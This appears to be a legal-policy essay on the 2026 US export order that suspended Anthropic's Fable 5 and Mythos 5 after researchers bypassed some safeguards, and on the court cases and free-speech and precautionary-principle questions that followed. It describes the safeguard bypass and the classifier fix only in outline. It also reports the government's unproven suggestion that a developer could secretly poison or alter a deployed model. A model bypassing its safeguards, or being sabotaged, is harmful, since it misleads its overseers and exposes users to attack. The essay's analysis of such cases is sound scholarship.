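Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before the release, Anthropic worked with the US government and Britain's AI security institute to test Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted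 to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, then found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. The government learned of this. The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was and what happened next.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has given the fullest account of the government's position. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents it alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the order was a reluctant last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety.

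Anthropic responded on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen a demonstration in which the bypassed model found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. According to Anthropic, the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow bypass. The company argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypass techniques, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

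The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Officials may well have asked for a fix while giving Anthropic very little in writing, and Anthropic may have declined because it thought the finding was trivial. The disagreement is about how much the bypass let people do, and a written report with test results could have largely settled it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, quotes the letter as saying that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence to supply either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited section 4817 and section 744.22. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported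 that he cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick repeated the legal standard without explaining what evidence met it.

BIS has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly, but Just Security explains that they have typically concerned chips or chipmaking equipment for specific customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

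### How the government lifted the order

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic on 14 June. The company's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the next day, and daily talks followed.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards for certain trusted partners. Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, so the government released the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if it trusted the customers more than the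 filters.

The Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He didn't publish any test results or say what would lead the Department to impose the controls again.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable had produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which the company had left out of its first statement. But all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7,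 could produce the same demonstration.

### The evidence on each of the four links

The government's strongest evidence was about capability, and much of it came from Anthropic. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official could reasonably believe a developer's warning that its own product is dangerous, even though such a statement also works as advertising. In Mayer Brown's view, the models' reported capabilities gave the Department's finding of an unacceptable risk "a factual basis in public record".

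The evidence that attackers could reach this capability was much weaker. The Amazon report proved that someone could get Fable to do some things its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic says these were routine defensive tasks. It deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, and in its view the bypass allowed only requests of this kind and did not give access to dangerous abilities. It also says no tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Sacks's phrase about a cyber weapon implies something far worse, but the government has published nothing to support it.

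The Amazon report was hardly relevant to Mythos 5, because that version had fewer safeguards to bypass and Anthropic protected it mainly by choosing who could use it. To show that foreign intelligence services could reach it, the government would have needed evidence about the partners, such as stolen accounts or poor vetting, and no such evidence is public.

Anthropic's comparison with eight other models bears directly on marginal risk, because an attacker gains nothing by bypassing Fable's safeguards if a cheaper model can produce the same attack code. Anthropic showed that the flaws in the Amazon report were easy to find, but models that perform equally well on easy tasks may differ on harder ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show what Fable would do for someone who extended the technique to harder targets. The government could have tested this, and it may have done so in secret.

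A recall works better for a model like Fable than for one that people can download. The weights stayed on servers under Anthropic's control, so the company could cut off every user within hours. Foreign spies lost access to Fable but could still use any of the other models.

The order also hindered security work. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI security institute lost access while evaluating the models, so the restriction interrupted the collection of evidence about the risk. Rozenshtein adds that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could have excluded some researchers needed to fix the problem.

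The order may also have led Anthropic to improve its classifier, which it did in less than three weeks. If the company had refused to act without an order, as Sacks claims, the new classifier is a benefit of the order. But an order meant to force a repair needs to last only until the repair is done, and Lutnick set no end date.

How well this evidence supports the order depends heavily on the standard. The evidence probably satisfies "unacceptable risk", because the model was powerful and its safeguards had a known gap. A standard of "specific and articulable facts" about a particular foreign intelligence service would be much harder to meet. And if the Department had considered the factors in section 4817, it would have had to address the fact that a Chinese model could reproduce the one attack demonstration in the Amazon report.

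### What Congress asked and what Kessler answered

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions, including which "evidentiary thresholds" the Department had applied. They asked what the factual basis was for finding a risk of military-intelligence use, and who had carried out the technical evaluations. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the Department had tested them all against the same standard. Other questions concerned the warning Anthropic had received, its chance to fix the problem, and the criteria for lifting the order.

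These are good questions, and they cover most of the four links. The members asked for a response by 26 June and offered to hear secret material in a classified session. The Department doesn't appear to have published a written reply.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered a question about reports that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. He said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". He said that this kind of assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026).

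Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, its assessment seems an odd basis for a recall. But CAISI may have reached that view only during the later talks, or officials may have decided that even strong safeguards weren't enough for a model this capable. CAISI's own report would show which explanation is right, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

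Kessler also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. This is a fair description of how BIS normally uses these letters, but it doesn't fully answer the House members, who had asked about the separate process that section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology. Lutnick had cited section 4817 as one of his two grounds.

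Interagency review can delay a decision, but it can also improve the evidence. An Energy Department laboratory or the National Security Agency might have asked for the comparison with other models before the letter went out, instead of leaving Anthropic to run it afterwards.

### Is remote access an export?

The order depended on treating remote use of a model as an export, although the Department had previously said that such use was not one. People who use Fable send it text over the internet and receive text back, but they never receive the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Members would have had little reason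 to pass it if they thought BIS already had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. The Department's best reply is probably distillation, which means training a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a finished program's source code, yet the regulations don't treat showing the program to a foreign national as a deemed export.

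Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and BIS controls some hacking tools. An answer from Fable that helped someone build such a tool might therefore count as an export, even though access to Fable does not. On this theory, the legal question depends on evidence of how well the safeguards work. A ban on all foreign users is hard to justify if the filters reliably block dangerous answers, because there are then few exports to control, but it looks more reasonable as a precaution if the filters fail often.

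Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that a legal system built to control things may not be able to govern capabilities. That is a fair criticism of the statute, but it doesn't determine what the Department may do under current law. A foreign intelligence officer who gets working attack code from a server in Virginia may be as dangerous as one who steals the software, and a government has good reason to want the power to prevent both.

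The letter's worldwide reach raises a similar problem. Section 744.22 names particular countries, and Mayer Brown calls using it against every foreign person "without precedent". The Department can point out that the regulation covers "diversion", and that a Russian agent could use an account registered in Canada. But this argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful product, unless officials also had to show that such diversion was likely.

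A court might never independently decide whether access to a model is an export. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, but it based that ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress has exempted export controls from the part of the Act it relied on. Under the test in *Changji Esquel*, a plaintiff has to show that the Department's reading is clearly wrong, so a doubtful reading could survive.

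### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and didn't sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and it employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion asked for a preliminary injunction and alleged that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the law on emergency economic powers.

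Legion complained that BIS had given Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, and that all leading models can find flaws in code. The last argument concerns marginal risk, and the exemption from review would have made it hard for a judge to consider. Legion might have answered that if access is not an export, the Department was not acting under the Export Control Reform Act and couldn't claim the Act's exemption.

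Legion also argued that the emergency powers law protects "informational materials", such as books and films, and that Fable's answers qualify. The *Harvard Law Review* essay describes this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. But section 4817 bars the Commerce Secretary from using that section to control technology that falls under the same protection. Since Lutnick relied on section 4817, Legion's argument may be stronger than the essay suggests, although a court would still have to accept that a model's answers are informational materials, as books are.

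No court ruled on any of this, because Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A government that lifts its orders within weeks may never have to answer that question in court, and it can use the same power again.

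### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the limited launch "bad news". The advocacy group also cites an Axios report that the administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

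The government needed even less evidence for this restriction than for the order against Anthropic. Because it made a request, it didn't have to allege an unacceptable risk or cite a statute, and OpenAI had no order to challenge. Weak evidence may be enough to justify a restriction as mild as a 12-day delay. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. A developer deciding whether to agree to a voluntary delay therefore has to consider how little proof BIS needs to impose one.

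The framework was due by 1 August. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration finalised it in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders could not tell which models it covers or who has seen it.

The government has a case for keeping parts of the framework secret, since attackers could use a detailed list of cyber tests to learn which abilities matter most. It seems to have a much weaker case for hiding how many tests a model must fail, whether testers compare it with rival models, or how a developer can contest a result.

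BIS already has a way to publish such a threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that once the government has identified the technical features that worry it, BIS could add them to 0Y521, a temporary category of its public control list. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence.

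## How far do courts defer when the stated ground is national security?

American judges rarely dispute an official's view of what threatens the country. They are more willing to ask whether the official obeyed the statute, had real evidence and gave the company a chance to respond to that evidence. Congress has barred courts from asking most of these questions about export controls, so the best guide to how they might treat other restrictions on AI models is past disputes over foreign investment, Chinese companies, a social media app and military suppliers.

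### Ralls: seeing the unclassified evidence

In 2012 Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, in and around restricted Navy airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, objected. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies, but nobody told Ralls what evidence the order was based on. The statute required only "credible evidence" that the foreign owner might threaten national security, and it barred courts from reviewing the President's decision.

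In *Ralls Corporation v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the statutory bar on judicial review of the president's decisions to block foreign acquisitions did not cover a complaint about procedure. Ralls had lawfully bought the wind farm companies, so the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process entitled it to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before losing them, but not to the classified evidence. The court did not consider whether the wind farms threatened national security, and the parties later settled.

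*Ralls* could matter most under statutes that bar judges from reviewing the facts. A developer that can't ask a court to weigh an evaluation may still be able to demand the unclassified parts of it and show the agency what the testers got wrong.

### Xiaomi: too little evidence

In January 2021 the Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Department relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence, which have military uses, and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics".

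In March 2021, a federal judge in Washington suspended the Defense Department's listing of Xiaomi in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*. The statute covered companies affiliated with the Chinese military, and the judge read "affiliated" as requiring something close to control. The Department had cited Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and an award given to its founder, which fell far short of that standard. Consumer electronics companies everywhere were investing in the same technologies, and hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award, including the head of an infant formula company. The judge also doubted that the security interest was pressing, since the Department had hardly used the statute for two decades. The government dropped the listing in May.

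The Department erred by offering evidence that applied equally well to many harmless companies. A test result has the same weakness if every rival model would get a similar score.

### TikTok: predicting what an adversary might do

The Supreme Court was far more deferential in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or lose access to app stores and hosting services. The government argued that China could obtain data on 170 million American users and use it for blackmail or espionage, but did not show that China had already done so.

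The Court upheld the law unanimously. It assumed that the law restricted speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a fairly demanding test, but still gave substantial deference to the government's prediction. The Court thought it reasonable to infer that China might use TikTok's data, because ByteDance is subject to Chinese laws that require companies to assist the intelligence services and China has a long record of collecting data on Americans. It based its decision on the public record and did not rely on the government's classified evidence.

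TikTok also made a marginal-risk argument, that many other apps collect similar data. The Court replied that the government does not have to address every part of a problem at once, and that TikTok's size and foreign control justified treating it differently. A developer that points to equally capable rivals could get the same answer. But foreign control set TikTok apart from most other apps, and an official who restricts one of several similar American models would need to find some other difference.

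*TikTok* gives an agency only limited support. Congress made the prediction in that case, after years of hearings and failed negotiations with the company, and the Court described its ruling as narrow. An official who acts after a weekend with a test report has a weaker claim to the same deference. President Trump also declined to enforce the law for about a year after the ruling, which makes the danger look less urgent than the government had told the Court.

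### Hesai: a right to answer before the decision

The Defense Department put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors (lidar) for cars, on a newer list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024. That October it withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company with additional grounds and evidence. The Department offered three pieces of evidence to show that the sensors had substantial military uses. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that the trial judge found only one useful, an online article about lidar's military applications and Hesai's growing share of the market. The judge still upheld the listing based on that article and some other material.

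It is hard to see why this evidence was so much better than the evidence against Xiaomi. The newer statute also covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry, which probably explains much of the difference.

On 18 August 2026, the D.C. Circuit reversed the decision on procedural grounds, without ruling on the evidence. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) first considered whether Hesai had lost anything that the Constitution protects. Under the "stigma-plus" test, a company must show that it lost a legal right as well as suffering damage to its reputation. Hesai met this test because the listing automatically excluded it from Defense Department contracts and some funding from other departments. It did not have to name a contract it wanted.

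The Department therefore had to warn Hesai, show it the unclassified evidence and consider its response before making the listing final. The government gave two reasons why it should not have to:

- Advance warning might let companies hide their ties to the Chinese state. Garcia accepted that an agency can sometimes act first, but it must show a "particularized" need. The Department had not explained how a publicly traded company that was already on the list would use the warning to escape.
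- Hesai had not shown what it would have said or how this would have changed the result. Garcia replied that the court could not presume a response would have made no difference, especially as Hesai had no chance to answer the new evidence before the decision.

Hesai stayed on the list even after it won, because the court left the listing in place while the Department corrected its procedure. The Department had by then listed the company again for 2026. Hesai had been listed for more than two and a half years when it won. A remedy like that would be almost worthless for an AI model, which its developer would probably have replaced long before the ruling.

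Four days before the *Hesai* decision, the same court rejected a due process claim from the drone maker DJI over the same list. DJI had argued only that the stigma was severe enough to broadly shut it out of its business, which is harder to prove than the loss of a specific right. McNabb (2026), in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*, reports that the court also found substantial evidence for one of the grounds for listing DJI.

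If the government restricted a model, its developer could probably use Hesai's argument. A licence requirement takes away the right to supply a product freely, and publicly calling the product a security threat damages the developer's reputation. The developer's case would be weaker if officials kept the order confidential, because the order would then carry less stigma.

### The California ruling on Anthropic

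The two rulings on Anthropic, an American company, show how differently judges can treat much the same events. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, by then renamed the Department of War, demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, then declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

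The Department formalised the designation the following week under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the company summary judgment on 27 August in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), deciding the case on undisputed facts without a trial.

Section 3252 of Title 10, the statute before Lin, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government gave its entire rationale in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

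The government's record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could do this. The company's staff testified that Claude does not change once the Department has installed it, and that Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see the Department's prompts. The government did not dispute this but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. However, the Department decides when to install a new version and tests it first, and the government offered no evidence that the Department's tests would miss the sabotage.

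Lin found the designation arbitrary and capricious, and said that it would fail even with "maximum deference". Apart from the weak technical case, she pointed to several signs that security was not the real reason:

- Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude as a product essential to national security.
- The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.
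- Michael was negotiating the contract when he wrote the risk assessment, although regulations assigned that job to the under secretary for intelligence.
- The Department stated that no milder measure would work, as the statute requires, but nothing showed that it had considered any.

Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. She used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), under which a court weighs how much the company stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that more safeguards would prevent, and how much those safeguards would burden the government. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 and could have "readily dispelled" the Department's misunderstanding of how Claude works. The government had shown no urgency, and secrecy was no obstacle, since the government later filed its whole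 record publicly.

In *Mathews* itself, however, the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before holding a hearing, partly because such decisions usually rest on routine, reliable medical reports, so a hearing would prevent few mistakes. By the same reasoning, a developer has a stronger claim to an early hearing if the evidence against its model comes from an improvised test than if it comes from a standard test that several laboratories have repeated.

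Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and supported the government in the parallel case. The uncertainty he describes is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Department was free to do, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

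### The D.C. Circuit ruling on Anthropic

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

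On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Department's systems posed a risk the Act covers. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Department's reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, apparently the same one that Lin had found thin.

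| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| View of the evidence | No articulable basis to suspect sabotage | "Ample support" |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all claims | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

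Differences between the statutes explain some of the disagreement. The 2018 Act refers to "any person", which describes an American company more easily than "an adversary", the term in section 3252. It also covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product, which a supplier might do openly, whereas Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts. The 2018 Act normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond to a proposed exclusion, but lets an agency postpone this step when national security is urgently at stake.

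The wording cannot fully explain the different outcomes, because the majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. Lin had held that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. But Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which went far beyond the military's own purchases and made it easier to infer that the government intended to punish the company.

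Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA worries that contractors can no longer tell what counts as a risk.

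On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because the full court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The majority's opinion is therefore an uncertain precedent.

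### What the Anthropic rulings mean for a capability evaluation

The Department wanted to use Claude for more things than Anthropic would allow, and the dispute was about whether it could trust Anthropic as a supplier. Neither case depended on a capability evaluation, and the Department was not worried that Claude was too powerful. Still, each ruling suggests how a judge might handle an order based on test results.

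Under Lin's approach, an agency has to explain how the harm would happen and take account of tests it already has. In the invented Heron example, the government would need to explain how a foreign attacker could use the public version of Heron, with its filters on, to build a working attack. It should also show the developer its unclassified results first. The developer might reply within a day that the testers used a version no customer can reach.

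The government could skip this step if it had a specific reason to act quickly. If Heron's weights were about to go online, for example, a warning might lead the developer or a member of its staff to publish them early, and no later order could retrieve the copies. Courts similarly allow the government to freeze a terrorist group's bank account before giving notice, because the money could otherwise disappear. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access at any time, so the government would have to show that attackers were likely to do serious damage during the few days it takes to get a reply. Without such an emergency, *Hesai* suggests, verbal evidence like that behind the June 2026 export order, as Anthropic describes it, would rarely be enough.

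The D.C. Circuit's ruling is more helpful to a government with inconclusive tests. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, reports that the judges focused at the hearing on whether Claude is a "black box". Fortune reports that government lawyers had made a similar argument in California, calling AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them. If a court counts this opacity as part of the risk, a developer can't clear its model with a good test result alone.

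A government can consistently call models too opaque to test and still restrict one because of a test. If Heron writes 70 working attacks, it can write attacks, but if it writes none, the testers may just have used poor prompts. Opacity is therefore a better reason to doubt a reassuring result than an alarming one. But opacity doesn't help show that attackers can get past the filters or that rival models are less capable.

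The D.C. Circuit case also concerned the military as a customer. Judges have good reason not to choose the Pentagon's software, and a buyer can reasonably reject a product over a vague doubt. An order that stops hospitals and banks from using a model regulates other people's choices, so the April order's concern about managing military purchases does not obviously apply to it.

Lin's ruling on retaliation could matter too, because a developer that has criticised the government may argue that a restriction is punishment. If the developer shows that its criticism was a substantial motive, the government must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. A written threshold and a test report that predate the dispute would be excellent evidence of this, while a four-page memo that an official writes after the announcement would be close to the worst. Because this is a constitutional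 claim, a judge may also consider emails and testimony from outside the agency's record.

### Are weights or outputs speech?

Anthropic's First Amendment claim was about what its executives said in public. Neither court had to decide whether a model's weights or answers are themselves speech, and that question remains unsettled. If they are speech, a government would need much better evidence to restrict a model.

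The closest precedent on model weights concerns encryption. In the 1990s, export regulations required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never decided it because the government relaxed the rules. The Sixth Circuit took a similar view of source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

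Model weights are a harder case than source code. Rozenshtein argues that they aren't speech in the same way, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn what a programmer thinks. But people don't read the numbers in a music file either, and the file is clearly protected. The difference may be that the file records a song that was already someone's expression, while nobody composed a model's weights in order to say something. However, some developers deliberately shape a model's character and opinions, which looks more like expression.

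The strongest argument for protecting a model's outputs is that the First Amendment also protects the user's right to receive information. A federal judge in Florida was not persuaded in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) and declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's words as speech. The lawsuit was brought by the mother of a boy who had died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot. The argument for protection is even weaker when a model breaks into a server on its own, because what the government wants to stop is mostly an act.

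If a court found that an order restricted speech, the government would bear the burden of proof, and the amount of proof would depend on why it was restricting the model. A rule aimed at what software does, regardless of any message, usually gets intermediate scrutiny. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court said that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them "in a direct and material way". The rule also can't restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The government that cut off all of Heron's foreign users would therefore have to show that the order would stop attackers and explain why it also had to cover foreign hospitals, two issues a court might never reach under ordinary review.

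A rule aimed at the content of speech usually gets strict scrutiny, which means the government needs a compelling reason and must choose the least restrictive measure that works. An order to stop a model from explaining how pathogens spread might face this test. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied it to California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state relied on psychological studies that linked such games to aggression. The Court found that the studies showed correlation rather than cause, and that the effects were small and similar in size to those of watching cartoons. It said that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". An uplift trial would answer the first criticism, because random assignment can establish cause. The comparison with cartoons is a marginal-risk argument, and the government lost on it in *Brown*, unlike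 in *TikTok*.

Courts may apply even these tests less strictly when the government cites national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding standard to a law that barred Americans from training foreign terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation. It upheld the law, largely because it trusted the government's prediction that such help would free up resources for violence. A government could make a similar prediction about a model that gives attackers expert advice. But the Court also said that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

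A licence requirement raises a further difficulty, because it stops speech before anyone has shown that the speech is harmful. Courts are especially suspicious of this. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required three safeguards:

1. The censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof.
2. Any restriction before the court rules must be brief and serve only to preserve the status quo.
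3. The court must decide promptly.

The *Bernstein* panel found that the export regulations lacked these safeguards. An is-informed letter would also fail, since it puts the burden on the company, has no time limit and is largely exempt from court review. A statute that met the *Freedman* standard might let an agency halt a release for, say, two weeks, after which the agency would have to bring its test results to a judge or allow the release.

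The government could answer that its licences do not depend on the content of any message. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large gatherings in parks, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral scheme does not need all the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials must still follow standards clear enough for a court to check their decisions. A published capability threshold might meet that requirement, but a standard of "unacceptable risk" probably would not.

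## What proof does precautionary regulation require?

In Europe, the precautionary principle lets a government take protective measures before a serious risk is scientifically certain. This standard looks far more generous to governments than the one in the American speech cases. European courts still require a regulator to first obtain a scientific assessment that gives real grounds for concern, and they have rejected the reading, sometimes put forward by critics, that the principle permits regulation without evidence. Other conditions then limit how far the regulator can go.

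### The assessment comes first

The main official guide is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The EU's founding treaty required precaution in environmental policy but didn't define it, so the Commission explained how it would apply the principle to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. Officials can rely on precaution when someone has identified a possible harm and a scientific evaluation can't determine the risk with enough certainty. The evaluation should be as complete as possible and state what the scientists don't know.

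The Commission divides a risk assessment into four parts. For a pesticide, scientists would ask what harm it can do, how much harm a given dose does, how much of it reaches people or wildlife, and how likely and severe the resulting damage is. Officials should attempt all four before they act, even if the data are incomplete.

A capability evaluation mostly covers the first two parts. In the Heron example, the institute did not test whether an attacker could get working attacks from the public version, which is a question about exposure.

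The Commission also separates the caution that scientists build into an assessment from the precaution that officials apply afterwards. Scientists may assume the worst where data are missing, but several worst-case assumptions together will exaggerate the risk. AI testers do something similar when they remove a model's safeguards, allow it many attempts and report its best result. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a danger, but an official who treats that result as typical and then adds a margin for uncertainty counts the same uncertainty twice.

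The European Commission considers how much risk society should accept a political decision. American officials make the same kind of decision when they call a risk "unacceptable" under the export rules. The difference is that under the European guidance, officials should have a scientific evaluation when they decide. According to the guidance, the right response may be to fund research or do nothing.

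### Pfizer: unproven but not hypothetical

In December 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers withdrew permission to use four antibiotics in feed to make farm animals grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, making related human medicines useless.

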